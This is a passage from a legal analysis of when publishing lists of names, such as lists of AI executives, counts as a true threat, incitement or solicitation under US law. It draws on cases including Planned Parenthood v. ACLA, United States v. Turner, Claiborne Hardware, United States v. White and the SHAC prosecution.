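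The second dispute is the prosecution of James Comey, a former director of the FBI. In May 2025 he posted on Instagram a photograph of seashells arranged to read "86 47", with the caption "cool shell formation on my beach walk". He deleted it after complaints and wrote that he had not realised some people associated the numbers with violence. On 28 April 2026 a grand jury in North Carolina indicted him on charges of threatening the president and violating section 875(c).

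Comey denies the charges and, in July, asked the court to dismiss them. His lawyers argued that the photograph was protected political speech, according to PBS's *Comey says seashells post was political speech, not a threat* (2026). In *The United States' Response in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Indictment*, the Justice Department said the post was a true threat, but argued mainly that a jury should decide whether it was.

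On 25 September Judge Louise Flanagan moved Comey's arraignment, where he would enter a plea, to January 2027, and she will set a trial date after that. Her order calls the motions "ripe for decision", according to Raw Story's *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027 with 'true threat' challenge* (2026). Besides the true threat argument, Comey claims that the prosecution is vindictive and selective, and he wants the court to disclose grand jury proceedings and suppress evidence. The motions were still pending on 23 October, when Molly Roberts reported on them for the legal site Lawfare in *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case* (2026). A few days later prosecutors brought a separate case, unrelated to the seashells, accusing Comey of sharing national defence information in 2016, according to Deese's *James Comey charged in national defense information leak case* (2026).

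The prosecution looks weak on both questions. Sullum, a strong critic of the case, notes that people openly sell and wear "86 47" merchandise, and that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, conceded that the slogan is "posted constantly" without federal charges. Blanche also said that investigators had found further evidence over 11 months. He did not describe it, but it could conceivably bear on what Comey understood.

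The Justice Department's argument about juries may matter more to ordinary speakers than the outcome. Mizelle treated the existence of a threat as a question of fact for the jury, as courts usually do. But the justices in *Watts* decided for themselves that there was no threat, and so did Moss, in a case where the two sides agreed on the facts. If judges leave all but the clearest cases to juries, the author of an ambiguous list could go through an arrest, a search and a trial before winning.

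### Has Counterman made convictions harder?

Many scholars expected *Counterman* to make threats much harder to punish. They feared that deluded stalkers might escape conviction because they did not understand the effect of their messages, and that victims might find it harder to get protective orders. In *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech* (2026), the first empirical study of the decision's effects, researcher Jordan Birnholtz and law professor Matthew Kugler examined civil and criminal cases in federal and state courts. They concluded that most of these fears had not come true.

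In federal courts, *Counterman* had barely changed jury instructions and had not led to any convictions being overturned. After *Elonis*, federal juries in many places already had to find purpose or knowledge, which is a higher standard than the recklessness *Counterman* requires. Some state courts, however, vacated convictions because the jury had received the wrong instruction, as happened in Counterman's own case. No state court had struck down a stalking or harassment statute. Most did not apply the recklessness rule to protective orders, although a minority of states had extended it to civil cases.

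Federal courts have cited *Counterman* as a reason to admit damaging evidence of the speaker's intent. Once a defendant's state of mind is an element of the offence, prosecutors have a reason to show the jury his other posts, searches and messages, which might otherwise be excluded as unfairly prejudicial.

The study covers less than three years of decisions, and court records can't show how many threats prosecutors decided not to charge, or how many people spoke more freely. Birnholtz and Kugler also think the present position is fragile because it depends on state courts' assumptions that *Counterman* doesn't apply to civil cases and that many stalking laws fall outside the law of threats, both of which the Supreme Court could reject.

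### What the test means for a list

Naming people does not by itself express an intention to harm them, so a prosecutor has to show from the context that a list of names is a threat. A page headed "The people building superintelligence", followed by 20 names, is a description. Adding home addresses makes the page more dangerous, but does not make it a statement about what its author will do.

A threat is easiest to find in the words around the names. If Segari had put 20 names beneath her slogan, the jury would have had the same declaration with much clearer victims. The author's conduct can also make a list threatening. Sending a copy to an executive's home with the executive's name circled is more likely to be a threat than posting the list on a website, because it singles out the recipient and gives them a reason to ask why.

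Recent events are the most contested kind of context. In *Planned Parenthood v. ACLA*, which concerned posters of abortion doctors, and *United States v. Turner*, which concerned a blogger's posts about judges, courts counted earlier murders as part of what made the speech a threat. Moss would not count the shooting near the White House in the same way when he considered a flag. The cases can be reconciled because doctors had been murdered after similar posters named them, while nobody had connected the "8647" slogan to an attack. Lists of AI executives fall between the posters and the slogan. Moreno-Gama allegedly carried one to an attack, but investigators say it was his own document, so a reader could not infer from his case that people named on public lists get attacked.

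The people named in his document would have had good reason to be afraid, but the names could amount to a threat under section 875(c) only if he sent them to somebody, as he may have done in the email to his former college.

A speaker's state of mind will probably become easier to prove as violence against AI executives becomes more widely known. Before April 2026, someone who published the executives' addresses might have persuaded a jury that it had not occurred to him that they would feel threatened. Someone who publishes them now, after posting praise for the firebombing, would find it much harder to persuade a jury of that, and the jury would probably see those posts.

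## Why did courts treat posters of abortion doctors as threats?

In 1999 an Oregon jury ordered a group of anti-abortion activists to pay more than $100 million over two posters and a website, none of which contained an explicit threat. A federal appeals court upheld the finding against them in 2002, by one vote. The majority reasoned that similar posters had come out before the killings of three other doctors, so a doctor who appeared on a new one would expect to be next. The ruling is the leading American precedent for treating a published list of names as a threat, and it still binds federal trial judges in California.

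### The earlier posters and the murders

On 10 March 1993 Michael Griffin shot and killed David Gunn, a doctor, as he entered an abortion clinic in Pensacola, Florida. Activists had already circulated "WANTED" and "unWANTED" posters with Gunn's photograph and address. That August a gunman killed George Patterson, who ran the clinic where Gunn had worked and who had also appeared on a "WANTED" poster. In July 1994 Paul Hill murdered a third doctor, John Bayard Britton, after helping to prepare an "unWANTED" poster about him. Judge Pamela Rymer relied on these killings in her argument in the Ninth Circuit's *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists*.

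None of the posters asked anyone to kill. One poster of Gunn invited readers to pray, fast and write to him, and one of Britton accused him of "crimes against humanity". The link between the posters and the murders was also weaker than the order of events suggests. Hill is the only killer known to have worked on his victim's poster, and it is uncertain whether Patterson was killed because of his work or in a robbery.

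Many anti-abortion activists condemned the murders. Some who thought force was justified broke away in 1994 and founded the American Coalition of Life Activists (ACLA), based in Portland, Oregon. Andrew Burnett, one of its directors, said that anyone who condemned violence against abortion "probably wouldn't have felt comfortable working with us". Several directors had signed statements defending Griffin or Hill. Another defendant, Michael Bray, had been in federal prison for conspiring to bomb ten clinics and had written a book called *A Time to Kill*.

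### What the coalition published

ACLA released its "Deadly Dozen" poster at a press conference in Washington in January 1995. The poster, headed "GUILTY", accused 13 doctors of crimes against humanity and gave home addresses for several of them. It offered $5,000 for information leading to a doctor's arrest, conviction and loss of a medical licence. The next day the FBI offered the doctors protection and advised them to wear bulletproof vests. ACLA's allies knew this when they reprinted the poster two months later, in a magazine with the grim reaper on its cover.

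In August 1995 the coalition released a poster of one doctor, Robert Crist, outside a courthouse in St Louis. The poster had the same heading and included his photograph and his home and work addresses. It said readers could "write, leaflet or picket his neighborhood", and ACLA promised $500 to any affiliate that used methods within its guidelines to persuade him to stop performing abortions.

The Nuremberg Files, which went online in January 1997, were much larger. Their stated purpose was to collect evidence so that courts could one day try abortion providers, as the Allies had tried Nazi leaders. The site listed about 200 people as "abortionists" and another 200 as judges, politicians, police, spouses and supporters of abortion rights. A key explained that black type meant a doctor was still working, grey meant wounded, and a line through the name meant dead. Gunn, Patterson and Britton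 had lines through their names.

### The verdict and the appeals

Four doctors and two clinics sued in October 1995. They relied mainly on the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act (FACE Act), a 1994 federal law that lets people sue anyone who uses force or a "threat of force" to intimidate them because they provide reproductive health services. They also claimed under RICO, the federal racketeering law.

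In February 1999 the jury found for the plaintiffs on every claim except the racketeering claims against two defendants. It awarded $526,336 in compensation under the FACE Act and $108.5 million in punitive damages. One of the doctors, James Newhall, received $375 in compensation and $14 million in punitive damages. The racketeering awards, which the law triples, added about $11.8 million.

Judge Robert Jones's *Order and Permanent Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 1999) then barred the defendants from threatening the plaintiffs, and from publishing the posters or adding the plaintiffs' details to the website "with specific intent to threaten". It also required them to surrender their copies. It did not require anyone to take the site down, as the Oregon branch of the ACLU noted when it praised the order's limits.

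In March 2001 three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously reversed the verdict. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that the law may not punish political speech merely because it makes harm by "an unrelated third party" more likely, according to the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights. Forty members of Congress were among those who protested the ruling. The Ninth Circuit reheard the case before 11 judges, who restored the verdict by six votes to five in May 2002. The Los Angeles Times' *Abortion Foes Are Ruled a Threat* reported that the split didn't follow the usual political lines. Stephen Reinhardt, one of the country's most liberal judges, dissented alongside the conservative Diarmuid O'Scannlain.

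The activists then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Department of Justice's *American Coalition v. Planned Parenthood*, a brief filed at the Court's invitation, described one of the questions as whether a public statement with no explicit threat can become a true threat because it resembles earlier statements. The Court declined in 2003 and has never answered that question.

The courts took longer to decide the damages. Jones upheld the full punitive award in 2004, but in *Planned Parenthood of the Columbia/Willamette Inc. v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2005) the Ninth Circuit ruled it unconstitutionally large. The Supreme Court had recently said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and these were about 200 times. The judges allowed nine times the compensation, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, or $4.73 million, according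 to the Los Angeles Times' *Damages Reduced in Clinic Harassment Case*. The activists had told the court that they could not pay even the compensation.

### How a poster became a threat

Rymer, writing for the majority, accepted that the posters contained no threatening language. But she held that a statement is a threat if a reasonable speaker would foresee that the people it concerns will take it as a serious expression of intent to harm them. Judges have to consider the whole context to decide that, she wrote, as the Supreme Court did in *Watts* when it considered the crowd's laughter.

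Context can also give an ordinary object a violent meaning. Rymer's best example was *United States v. Hart*, in which the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction of an activist who had parked two Ryder rental trucks in the driveways of an abortion clinic. A Ryder truck had carried the bomb that destroyed the federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and he knew the clinic's staff would make the connection. Rymer argued that the "GUILTY" posters worked the same way. Three times, someone had shot a doctor after an activist poster named him, and by 1995 the format had "acquired currency as a death threat". The first posters might have been purely political, but the later ones were not, because the format's meaning had changed.

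The coalition's statements showed that its members understood this. Burnett testified, "if I was an abortionist, I would be afraid". A magazine published by an allied group had reported in 1993 that Gunn's murder had made many doctors quit "out of fear for their lives". Rymer concluded that ACLA had chosen the poster format to frighten the four doctors into quitting too.

She treated the Nuremberg Files more leniently, holding that the First Amendment protected the site as a whole even though it named hundreds of people and offended many of them. It was a threat only to the four plaintiffs, because they had also appeared on the posters and the site tracked which doctors had been killed. So a site that merely collected names and accusations would have been lawful even under the majority's approach.

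### The objection that the speakers never promised violence

Kozinski, now writing for all five dissenters, accepted the majority's definition but argued that the evidence did not satisfy it. In his view, a threat warns of harm that the speaker or the speaker's associates will cause. A doctor's warning to "stop smoking or you'll die of lung cancer" is frightening, but it is not a threat, because the doctor does not control the disease. Kozinski cited the legal scholars Steven Gey and Jennifer Rothman, who had both argued that speakers must convey that they or their confederates will carry out the violence.

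By that test, the pattern that Rymer relied on was weak evidence. None of the defendants had killed anyone, and no one connected with the posters of Gunn and Patterson had killed those two doctors. Hill had worked on Britton's poster, but he was not a defendant, and the others who helped him with it did not turn to violence. If anything, the posters showed that "almost all people engaged in poster-making were non-violent". Kozinski also found no evidence that anyone had attacked a doctor after the coalition itself had named him. George Tiller, who was on the Deadly Dozen poster, had survived a shooting before it appeared. An anti-abortion extremist murdered him in 2009, but that was 14 years after the poster, so the poster is an unlikely cause.

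The plaintiffs' testimony supports both sides of the question of whether the posters were threats. Warren Hern, one of the doctors on the Deadly Dozen poster, took it to mean "Do what we tell you to do, or we will kill you", which is a threat by any definition. Elizabeth Newhall, another plaintiff, said she was afraid because "all the John Salvis in the world know who I am". John Salvi had murdered two clinic workers in Massachusetts in December 1994 and had nothing to do with the coalition. Her fear was reasonable, but she feared exposure to strangers, which is the danger most people on targeting lists face.

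*United States v. Dinwiddie* involved a clearer threat to Crist, one of the same plaintiffs. A protester told him to remember Gunn and warned that "this could happen to you". She also told one of his co-workers that they had not seen violence "until you see what we do to you". The Eighth Circuit found a threat, and Kozinski agreed because she had included herself among the people who would be violent. He thought this was missing from the case against the coalition, since no one in the coalition had said anything like that to the plaintiffs.

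Rymer answered that a speaker does not have to name the person who will carry out the attack. This is true, since many threats are anonymous, but the speaker must still be claiming to be on the attacker's side. The majority's strongest evidence on this point was the defendants' own record. They were united by the belief that killing doctors could be justified, one of them had conspired to bomb clinics, and in January 1996 they held a banquet honouring people imprisoned for anti-abortion violence. A doctor who knew this could reasonably suspect that the group might kill or send a killer.

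Judge Marsha Berzon, in a separate dissent, thought this evidence raised a First Amendment problem. The amendment protects people who argue that violence is justified. If a jury can use that argument to treat a protected poster as a threat, a speaker can lose a case because of two lawful acts. Berzon would have required proof that a public political statement was an unequivocal threat of violence against specific people, and that the speaker meant them to understand it that way.

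Berzon also objected to the government testimony the jury had heard. An FBI agent and two US marshals described the warnings they had given the doctors, and one testified that headquarters was taking the threat "very seriously". The majority allowed this as evidence of the doctors' state of mind. She replied that officials could make speech they disliked look like a threat simply by announcing that they considered it one. An AI company that receives a police warning about a list has good reason to hire guards, but a court should give the warning little weight when deciding whether the list is a threat.

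The dissenters probably read the posters more accurately on their own, but the majority better explained how this group had used them. The ruling is easier to defend as a judgment about a few people who had openly embraced killing than as a rule about posters. Kozinski feared that later courts would apply it as a rule, and that juries would read threats into neutral statements because of what unrelated people had done.

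### Would the verdict survive Counterman?

The Oregon jury decided the case under an objective standard. According to Berzon, the trial judge told jurors several times that the defendants' intentions did not matter in deciding whether a statement was a true threat. In 2023, the Supreme Court threw out Billy Counterman's conviction because of a similar instruction and required at least recklessness. The Oregon verdict would therefore be vulnerable today if that rule applies to civil suits.

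The majority's partial answer was that the FACE Act itself requires intent to intimidate, which it defines as putting someone in reasonable fear of bodily harm. A jury that found such intent would have found more than recklessness. However, the jury instruction on this point left out the part of the statute about the defendants' purpose, and Berzon described it as worded "ungrammatically and nearly incoherently".

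The injunction is easier to defend, because Jones applied a stricter definition when he issued it and found by clear and convincing evidence that the defendants had intended their statements as threats. Burnett's testimony and the decision to reprint the poster after the FBI's warning would probably also persuade a jury that the defendants were reckless, so a properly instructed jury might well have reached the same verdict.

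Birnholtz and Kugler noted that it is not settled whether *Counterman* covers civil cases such as this one. The argument that it should is strong, because the rule exists to stop speakers from silencing themselves. Kozinski pointed out in 2002 that damages can silence people more than an injunction, which at least tells them what they may not say. Berzon also drew on libel law, which is civil law, to argue that threat cases need a test of the speaker's state of mind. Justice Kagan made the same comparison 21 years later, though she chose the lower standard of recklessness.

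*Counterman* concerns what speakers understood about their words, so it does not resolve the disagreement between Rymer and Kozinski over whether the words conveyed a threat at all. Since the 2002 decision, the law on that question has moved somewhat towards the dissenters. The Supreme Court's definition in *Virginia v. Black* (2003) refers to speakers who mean to communicate their own intention to commit violence. In *United States v. Bagdasarian* (2011), Reinhardt, joined by Kozinski, overturned the conviction of a man who, during the 2008 election campaign, had posted messages about shooting Barack Obama. They held that urging others to shoot a candidate is not a threat to do it oneself. The 2002 decision remains binding in the Ninth Circuit, but a lawyer defending the author of a list could now cite good authority against it.

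### Hal Turner and the three judges

The second major case involved far more explicit language. Hal Turner, a blogger and internet radio host in New Jersey, was angry that three judges in Chicago had ruled that the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, did not apply to the states. On 2 June 2009 he wrote that the judges deserved to be killed, and that their deaths should send the rest of the judiciary the message "Obey the Constitution or die". He posted their photographs, work addresses and room numbers, with a map of the courthouse. According to *2d Circuit upholds Hal Turner's conviction for threatening to kill federal judges* (2013), he also wrote "I know how to get it done".

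Turner then reminded readers that in 2005 a gunman had killed the husband and mother of Joan Lefkow, a federal trial judge in Chicago whom he had earlier called worthy of death. He wrote that the appeals court apparently "didn't get the hint". The killer had lost a lawsuit before Lefkow and had no connection with Turner.

Prosecutors charged Turner under 18 U.S.C. § 115, which punishes threats against federal judges and other officials when the speaker intends to intimidate them or retaliate for their work. Two juries could not agree, and a third convicted him in 2010. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction by two votes to one in *United States v. Turner* (2013). Judge Debra Ann Livingston's majority opinion held that Turner had done more than advocate lawbreaking or wish for the judges' deaths in the abstract. The photographs, room numbers and map made the danger specific, and the remark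 about the hint made his purpose clear (see the passage quoted in Turley 2013, *Second Circuit Upholds Conviction Of Radio Host For Attacks On Judges*).

Judge Rosemary Pooler dissented. She accepted that Turner wanted the judges dead, but thought he was urging unnamed others to act. She therefore considered his posts advocacy of violence, which the government may punish only if it meets the stricter test for incitement, and prosecutors had not charged him with incitement. She also gave weight to his having addressed the public on a political matter, and thought a letter or email to the judges might have been a different case.

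Her objection is close to Kozinski's but weaker on these facts, because the coalition's posters recommended leaflets, prayer and prosecution, while Turner recommended death and claimed to know how to bring it about. Both courts nonetheless interpreted the statements partly in light of killings by other people, because the speakers had deliberately invoked those killings, through the poster format in Oregon and a direct reminder in Turner's case. The coalition and Turner also each identified a few people, showed readers where to find them and wanted those people to change what they did at work.

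### What would make a list of AI leaders a threat

The Oregon precedent would apply most directly if someone published lists of AI leaders in a recognisable style, attackers struck people on those lists, and someone else then copied the style knowing that the people they named would take it as a threat. One attack on Sam Altman does not create this pattern, because almost any list of AI leaders includes him. The murder of an obscure safety researcher who had appeared on a poster would be much closer to what happened to Gunn.

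Authors can also supply the missing context themselves. A page that crossed out Brian Thompson's name and listed five AI executives below it would resemble the scorecard in the Nuremberg Files, especially if its authors had publicly defended his killer. The number of people named also matters, because the Ninth Circuit treated 13 doctors on a poster differently from hundreds of names on a website. It would be hard to prosecute someone on this theory for publishing a list of 300 investors and engineers with their employers.

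Under *Turner*, a post can be a threat without an earlier series of lists. A blogger who wrote that three named executives deserved to die, posted maps of their offices and added that the industry had missed the hint when Thompson was shot would have done nearly everything that led to Turner's conviction. A post saying only that the executives were endangering humanity and should face trial would resemble the part of the Nuremberg Files that even the majority protected.

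The Oregon reasoning puts peaceful critics at risk, because strangers' violence can change what the critics' words mean. Rymer accepted that the first "WANTED" poster may have been lawful even though later ones in the same style were not. If a protest group has used mock "wanted" posters of AI executives for years, a murder by a stranger could make its next poster risky. *Counterman* would offer little protection after a widely reported murder, but the group could reduce the risk by abandoning the format, leaving out addresses and condemning the killing.

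Even a list with all these features would not let AI executives bring the lawsuit that the doctors won. The FACE Act protects people who provide or seek reproductive health services and people at places of worship, and section 115 covers federal officials, judges and their families. The racketeering claim was the only part of the Oregon case that did not depend on the plaintiffs' profession. The Supreme Court largely ruled out such claims in 2003, when it held in *Scheidler v. National Organization for Women* that protesters who disrupt a clinic have not committed extortion unless they obtain its property. Federal prosecutors could still charge the author of a threatening list under section 875(c), but they would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and the people on the list could not bring the charge themselves.

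## When does publishing names become incitement, solicitation or conspiracy?

A person who threatens nobody can still commit a crime by getting other people to act. In Hal Turner's case, Judge Pooler thought he was urging strangers to kill three judges rather than threatening them, so the government had to meet the stricter test for incitement. Prosecutors can also charge solicitation, or conspiracy, which is an agreement with others to commit a crime. A list on the open web will almost never meet the test for incitement, and prosecutors have usually relied on other charges.

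### The incitement test

In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a rally in Ohio that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1969, holding that the government may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. That test, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, still applies.

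Prosecutors must therefore prove intent, imminence and likelihood. Requiring intent protects a journalist whose profile of an executive happens to inspire an attack. The likelihood requirement protects someone whose calls for violence nobody is likely to follow, and the imminence requirement protects speakers whose listeners have time to reconsider. Justice Louis Brandeis explained the reason for the imminence requirement in 1927, writing that if there is time for discussion to expose an evil, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence".

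The Supreme Court applied the imminence element strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). Police were clearing a street during an antiwar demonstration when Gregory Hess shouted that the protesters would take the street "later", or possibly "again". Witnesses said that he did not seem to be urging the crowd on or speaking to anyone in particular. Indiana convicted him of disorderly conduct, and the Court reversed because at worst he had advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time".

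### The boycott list in Mississippi

*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) is probably the closest the Supreme Court has come to ruling on a targeting list. In 1966 black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, voted at a meeting of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to boycott white merchants until local leaders met their demands for racial equality. Volunteers stood outside the shops and noted which black customers went in. Organisers then read the names aloud at meetings in a church and printed them in a mimeographed paper, the Black Times. The trial judge found that neighbours shunned those named and called them traitors.

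Some of them also suffered violence. In four cases the evidence clearly showed that the boycott was the reason. Shots were fired at a house in two of these, a brick was thrown through a windscreen in the third and a flower garden was damaged in the fourth. The judge listed six other incidents, in which the motive was less certain. In 1969 Charles Evers, the NAACP's field secretary in Mississippi, told a crowd that if anyone was caught in a "racist" store, "we're gonna break your damn neck". The merchants sued, and the judge ordered the NAACP and more than 100 other defendants to pay about $1.25 million.

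The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that speech does not lose its protection "simply because it may embarrass others or coerce them into action". He also found nothing unlawful in standing outside a shop and recording names. People who had committed violence could be held liable for the damage they did, but other boycotters could not be held liable merely for belonging to the same movement. To hold a member liable for belonging to a group, a court must find that the group had unlawful goals and that the member specifically intended to further them.

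Stevens took the speeches more seriously, accepting that Evers's audience might have understood him to be inviting violence. He wrote that Evers could be liable for what others did if he had authorised, directed or ratified particular acts, if his speeches were likely to incite lawless action that followed within a reasonable time, or if they were evidence that he had given specific orders elsewhere. The merchants could prove none of these. With one possible exception, the violence in 1966 came weeks or months after Evers's April speech, and the judge had found that no violence followed the 1969 speeches. If it had, Stevens wrote, there would have been "a substantial question" about Evers's liability.

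The Port Gibson list was probably more dangerous than a bare list of names is today, because readers in a small town hardly needed addresses. It also named ordinary shoppers, who had much less power than the head of a company. An activist who publishes the names of investors in AI companies to shame them into selling is therefore in a strong legal position. If a stranger then attacks one of the investors, the activist is not responsible just because the attack followed the list.

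### Why a web page is seldom incitement

A list that stays online has no set time at which its readers are supposed to act. Someone may read it tonight or in three years, and may think about it for months. In *United States of America v. Darius Fullmer* (2009), the Third Circuit considered an activist website that had republished a list of violent tactics. Prosecutors connected the post to later crimes, but the earliest came more than three weeks afterwards, and the judges held that this was too long for imminence.

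A prosecutor could reply that imminence should be measured from when each reader opens the page, since a reader who is already angry may act at once. But every page would then meet the imminence requirement for as long as it stayed online, and the requirement would no longer protect anyone. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the author intended immediate action and that it was likely.

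Online speech can meet the test when it is tied to a time and an audience. A person who livestreams from outside an executive's house and tells the crowd to break in now is inciting them. The San Francisco document fits the test poorly, even if the emailed version included names and addresses, because Villalobos does not allege that anyone at the college was likely to attack the people in the document, let alone immediately.

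### Solicitation does not have to be urgent

A man who offers a gunman $10,000 to kill an executive months from now has already committed solicitation. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), a case about a law against offering or requesting child sexual abuse images, the Supreme Court explained why the First Amendment does not protect such offers. Michael Williams had offered to trade images of this kind in an internet chat room, where he was talking to an undercover agent. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that offers to engage in illegal transactions are "categorically excluded from First Amendment protection". He distinguished proposing a crime from advocating illegality in the abstract, which remains protected.

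*United States v. Hansen* (2023) applied the same idea to a broader law. Helaman Hansen had persuaded hundreds of noncitizens to pay him for help with "adult adoption", which he falsely said would make them US citizens. Prosecutors charged him under a statute that makes it a crime to encourage or induce a noncitizen to live in the country unlawfully. Read literally, the statute might cover someone who tells a grandmother to overstay her visa, so an appeals court struck it down.

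The Supreme Court restored it by seven votes to two. Justice Amy Coney Barrett read the words "encourages or induces" narrowly, to cover only solicitation and facilitation. Solicitation is intentionally encouraging an unlawful act, and is complete as soon as the encouragement occurs. Facilitation, also called aiding and abetting, is helping a wrongdoer with the intention of furthering an offence, and requires that somebody actually commit the offence. Words can be enough for either. Barrett wrote that speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act has no social value. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that ordinary people would read the statute's plain words and keep quiet.

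Under Barrett's phrase "a particular unlawful act", hoping that something bad will happen to the AI industry is too vague to count, but wanting a reader to kill one of the 20 people named on a targeting list is probably specific enough, even if the author leaves the choice of victim to the reader.

The general federal solicitation statute, 18 U.S.C. § 373, is narrower than the constitutional rule. It covers only violent felonies under federal law, and the circumstances must strongly corroborate the speaker's intention. The statute works well for threats against judges and federal officials, but the murder of a company executive is usually a state crime. Federal prosecutors would need a federal connection, such as a killing for hire arranged across state lines. California's solicitation law covers murder and requires two witnesses, or one witness and corroborating circumstances.

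### The juror's address

The hardest question is whether a list can count as solicitation when its author never explicitly asks anyone to commit a crime. In *United States v. William White* (2012), the Seventh Circuit said it can, at least when the author has a record like White's.

The case grew out of a much clearer solicitation. Matthew Hale, a white supremacist leader, asked a follower for the home address of Joan Lefkow, a Chicago judge. The follower, who was secretly working with the authorities, asked whether they were going to "exterminate the rat". Hale said he would fight within the law, but that the follower could do something himself if he wished. "Consider it done," the man said, and Hale answered, "Good." A jury convicted Hale, and he received 40 years in prison.

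William White ran a website for white supremacists and admired Hale. On 11 September 2008 he published the name, photograph, home address and telephone numbers of the foreperson of Hale's jury, whom the court calls Juror A. White described the juror as gay, Jewish and anti-racist, and blamed the juror for Hale's conviction. He did not ask readers to do anything. Juror A began to receive harassing text messages almost at once, but nobody made a personal threat or attacked the juror.

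Prosecutors relied on White's other writing. In 2005 he had said that everyone connected with Hale's trial "deserved assassination". Around the same time he declined to publish details of the agents and prosecutors in the case, because there was "so great a potential for action linked to such posting". In 2007 he posted the address of Elie Wiesel, the Holocaust survivor, and praised a man who had attacked Wiesel days earlier. In 2008 he published a post urging readers to kill a Canadian civil rights lawyer. All of this was still on the site when he posted Juror A's address.

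Two former members of White's organisation testified for the government but said they had never understood the post as a call to harm the juror. After the FBI searched White's home, he asked one of them to find out whether anyone was planning to harm the juror. The jury still convicted him, but Judge Lynn Adelman then acquitted him, ruling that the posts were not solicitations, even when read with the rest of the site, and that the First Amendment protected them.

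The appeals court restored the verdict. It reasoned that White had given loyal readers every reason to see Juror A as an enemy who deserved to die, and had then told them where Juror A lived. "All that was missing was an explicit solicitation to murder Juror A," the judges wrote. White's earlier remark about the potential for action showed that he understood the effect of publishing an address. His attempt to stop an attack could mean that he had never wanted one, or that he had changed his mind once the police were involved, and the jury was entitled to accept either explanation. The government did not need to identify a particular person White had asked, because he had appealed to any reader willing to act.

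White wanted the judge to tell jurors more about imminence. The appeals court said this might have misled them into thinking that the law protects requests for future crimes. The judge had already told them that speech is protected unless it is intended and likely to produce an imminent lawless act. That instruction was more favourable to White than solicitation law required, and the jurors still convicted him.

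The decision deserves some caution because the appeals court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the government, and it held only that a rational jury could convict. It also relied on inference where most solicitation cases have a request, a payment or a conversation. The trial judge's view seems just as reasonable if the post is considered alone, but it is harder to defend given that the same author had repeatedly urged the site's readers to kill people he described in similar terms.

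In an earlier ruling in the same case, in 2010, the appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove White wanted someone to harm the juror physically, and that wanting electronic or verbal harassment was not enough. Under this ruling, someone who publishes a safety researcher's details so that strangers will send rude messages has not solicited a violent felony, though he may have broken other laws.

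### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

The closest precedent involving a campaign against a company is the prosecution of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), which tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a firm that tested products on animals. The campaign began in Britain in 1999, after television footage showed abuse in one of the firm's laboratories. A newsletter printed the names and addresses of the firm's British directors, and protesters then vandalised their homes and cars. In February 2001 three masked people beat Brian Cass, the managing director, outside his home. When Huntingdon moved its financial base to the United States, activists formed an American branch of SHAC.

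The American campaigners targeted the businesses and investors Huntingdon depended on, including its bank, auditor, insurance broker and telephone provider. Their website published employees' names, home addresses and phone numbers. The head of the Dallas office of Marsh, the insurance broker, found her husband's and children's names on it, along with the children's school, the family's church and their car's number plate. Protesters glued pictures of mutilated animals to the outside of her house, and someone emailed to ask how she would feel if her son were cut open and filled with poison. Her seven-year-old twice picked up a kitchen knife to defend the family. The protests stopped after Marsh dropped Huntingdon.

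SHAC's site also celebrated illegal acts, which it called "direct action", but said that anonymous activists unconnected to the group had carried them out. In 2006 a New Jersey jury convicted the organisation and six people of conspiring to violate the Animal Enterprise Protection Act, a 1992 law against physically disrupting businesses that use animals. It also convicted some of them of stalking and of conspiring to harass people by telephone. The six people received prison terms of one to six years.

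The Third Circuit affirmed the convictions in 2009 but found that the First Amendment protected much of the website, including posts organising demonstrations at employees' homes within the limits that injunctions had set, reports of past crimes, and the list of violent tactics. The court also found that it protected a speech in Arkansas in which Kevin Kjonaas, SHAC's president, had praised violent methods.

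The court held that SHAC's messages became incitement when they coordinated "electronic civil disobedience", in which supporters flooded a company's website, phones and fax machines at the same time. SHAC admitted that this was illegal, supplied the tools and announced when to start. The court reasoned that the messages gave a schedule for a crime that was likely to happen.

Other speech was a true threat. Protesters carried photographs of Cass with his injuries marked in red, a warning that the next target might be hurt too. Lauren Gazzola, the campaign coordinator, stood outside a Marsh employee's house in Boston with a bullhorn, threatened to burn it down and said that the police could not protect him. A Massachusetts court had dismissed charges over that protest on First Amendment grounds, but the Third Circuit did not find this decisive, because the state court had considered only the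 protest and not the rest of the campaign. The judges asked whether Gazzola could reasonably foresee how the man would take her words. Since *Counterman*, the government would also have to prove that she was at least reckless, which would probably not be difficult on these facts.

The opinion is least clear about the addresses. The judges called the posts that shared personal information "more problematic", but their discussion of incitement dealt with the electronic attacks. They explained the harm of the addresses mainly in discussing the stalking charges. Employees' fear was reasonable because the site published where they lived and they could read there what had happened to other people it listed. The court upheld the stalking convictions of Jacob Conroy, who ran the website, because he had helped to make the stalking possible. That ruling does not make publishing an employee's home address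 a crime in itself.

SHAC's disclaimers failed because the evidence of control was strong. Kjonaas and Gazzola phoned companies to check that they had cut their ties with Huntingdon, and protests ended as soon as the companies confirmed this in writing. Kjonaas wrote in an email that SHAC could not take responsibility for future protests, and he proposed using another group's name. The NAACP in Mississippi had done nothing like this, and the merchants had found no evidence that its leaders had organised the violence.

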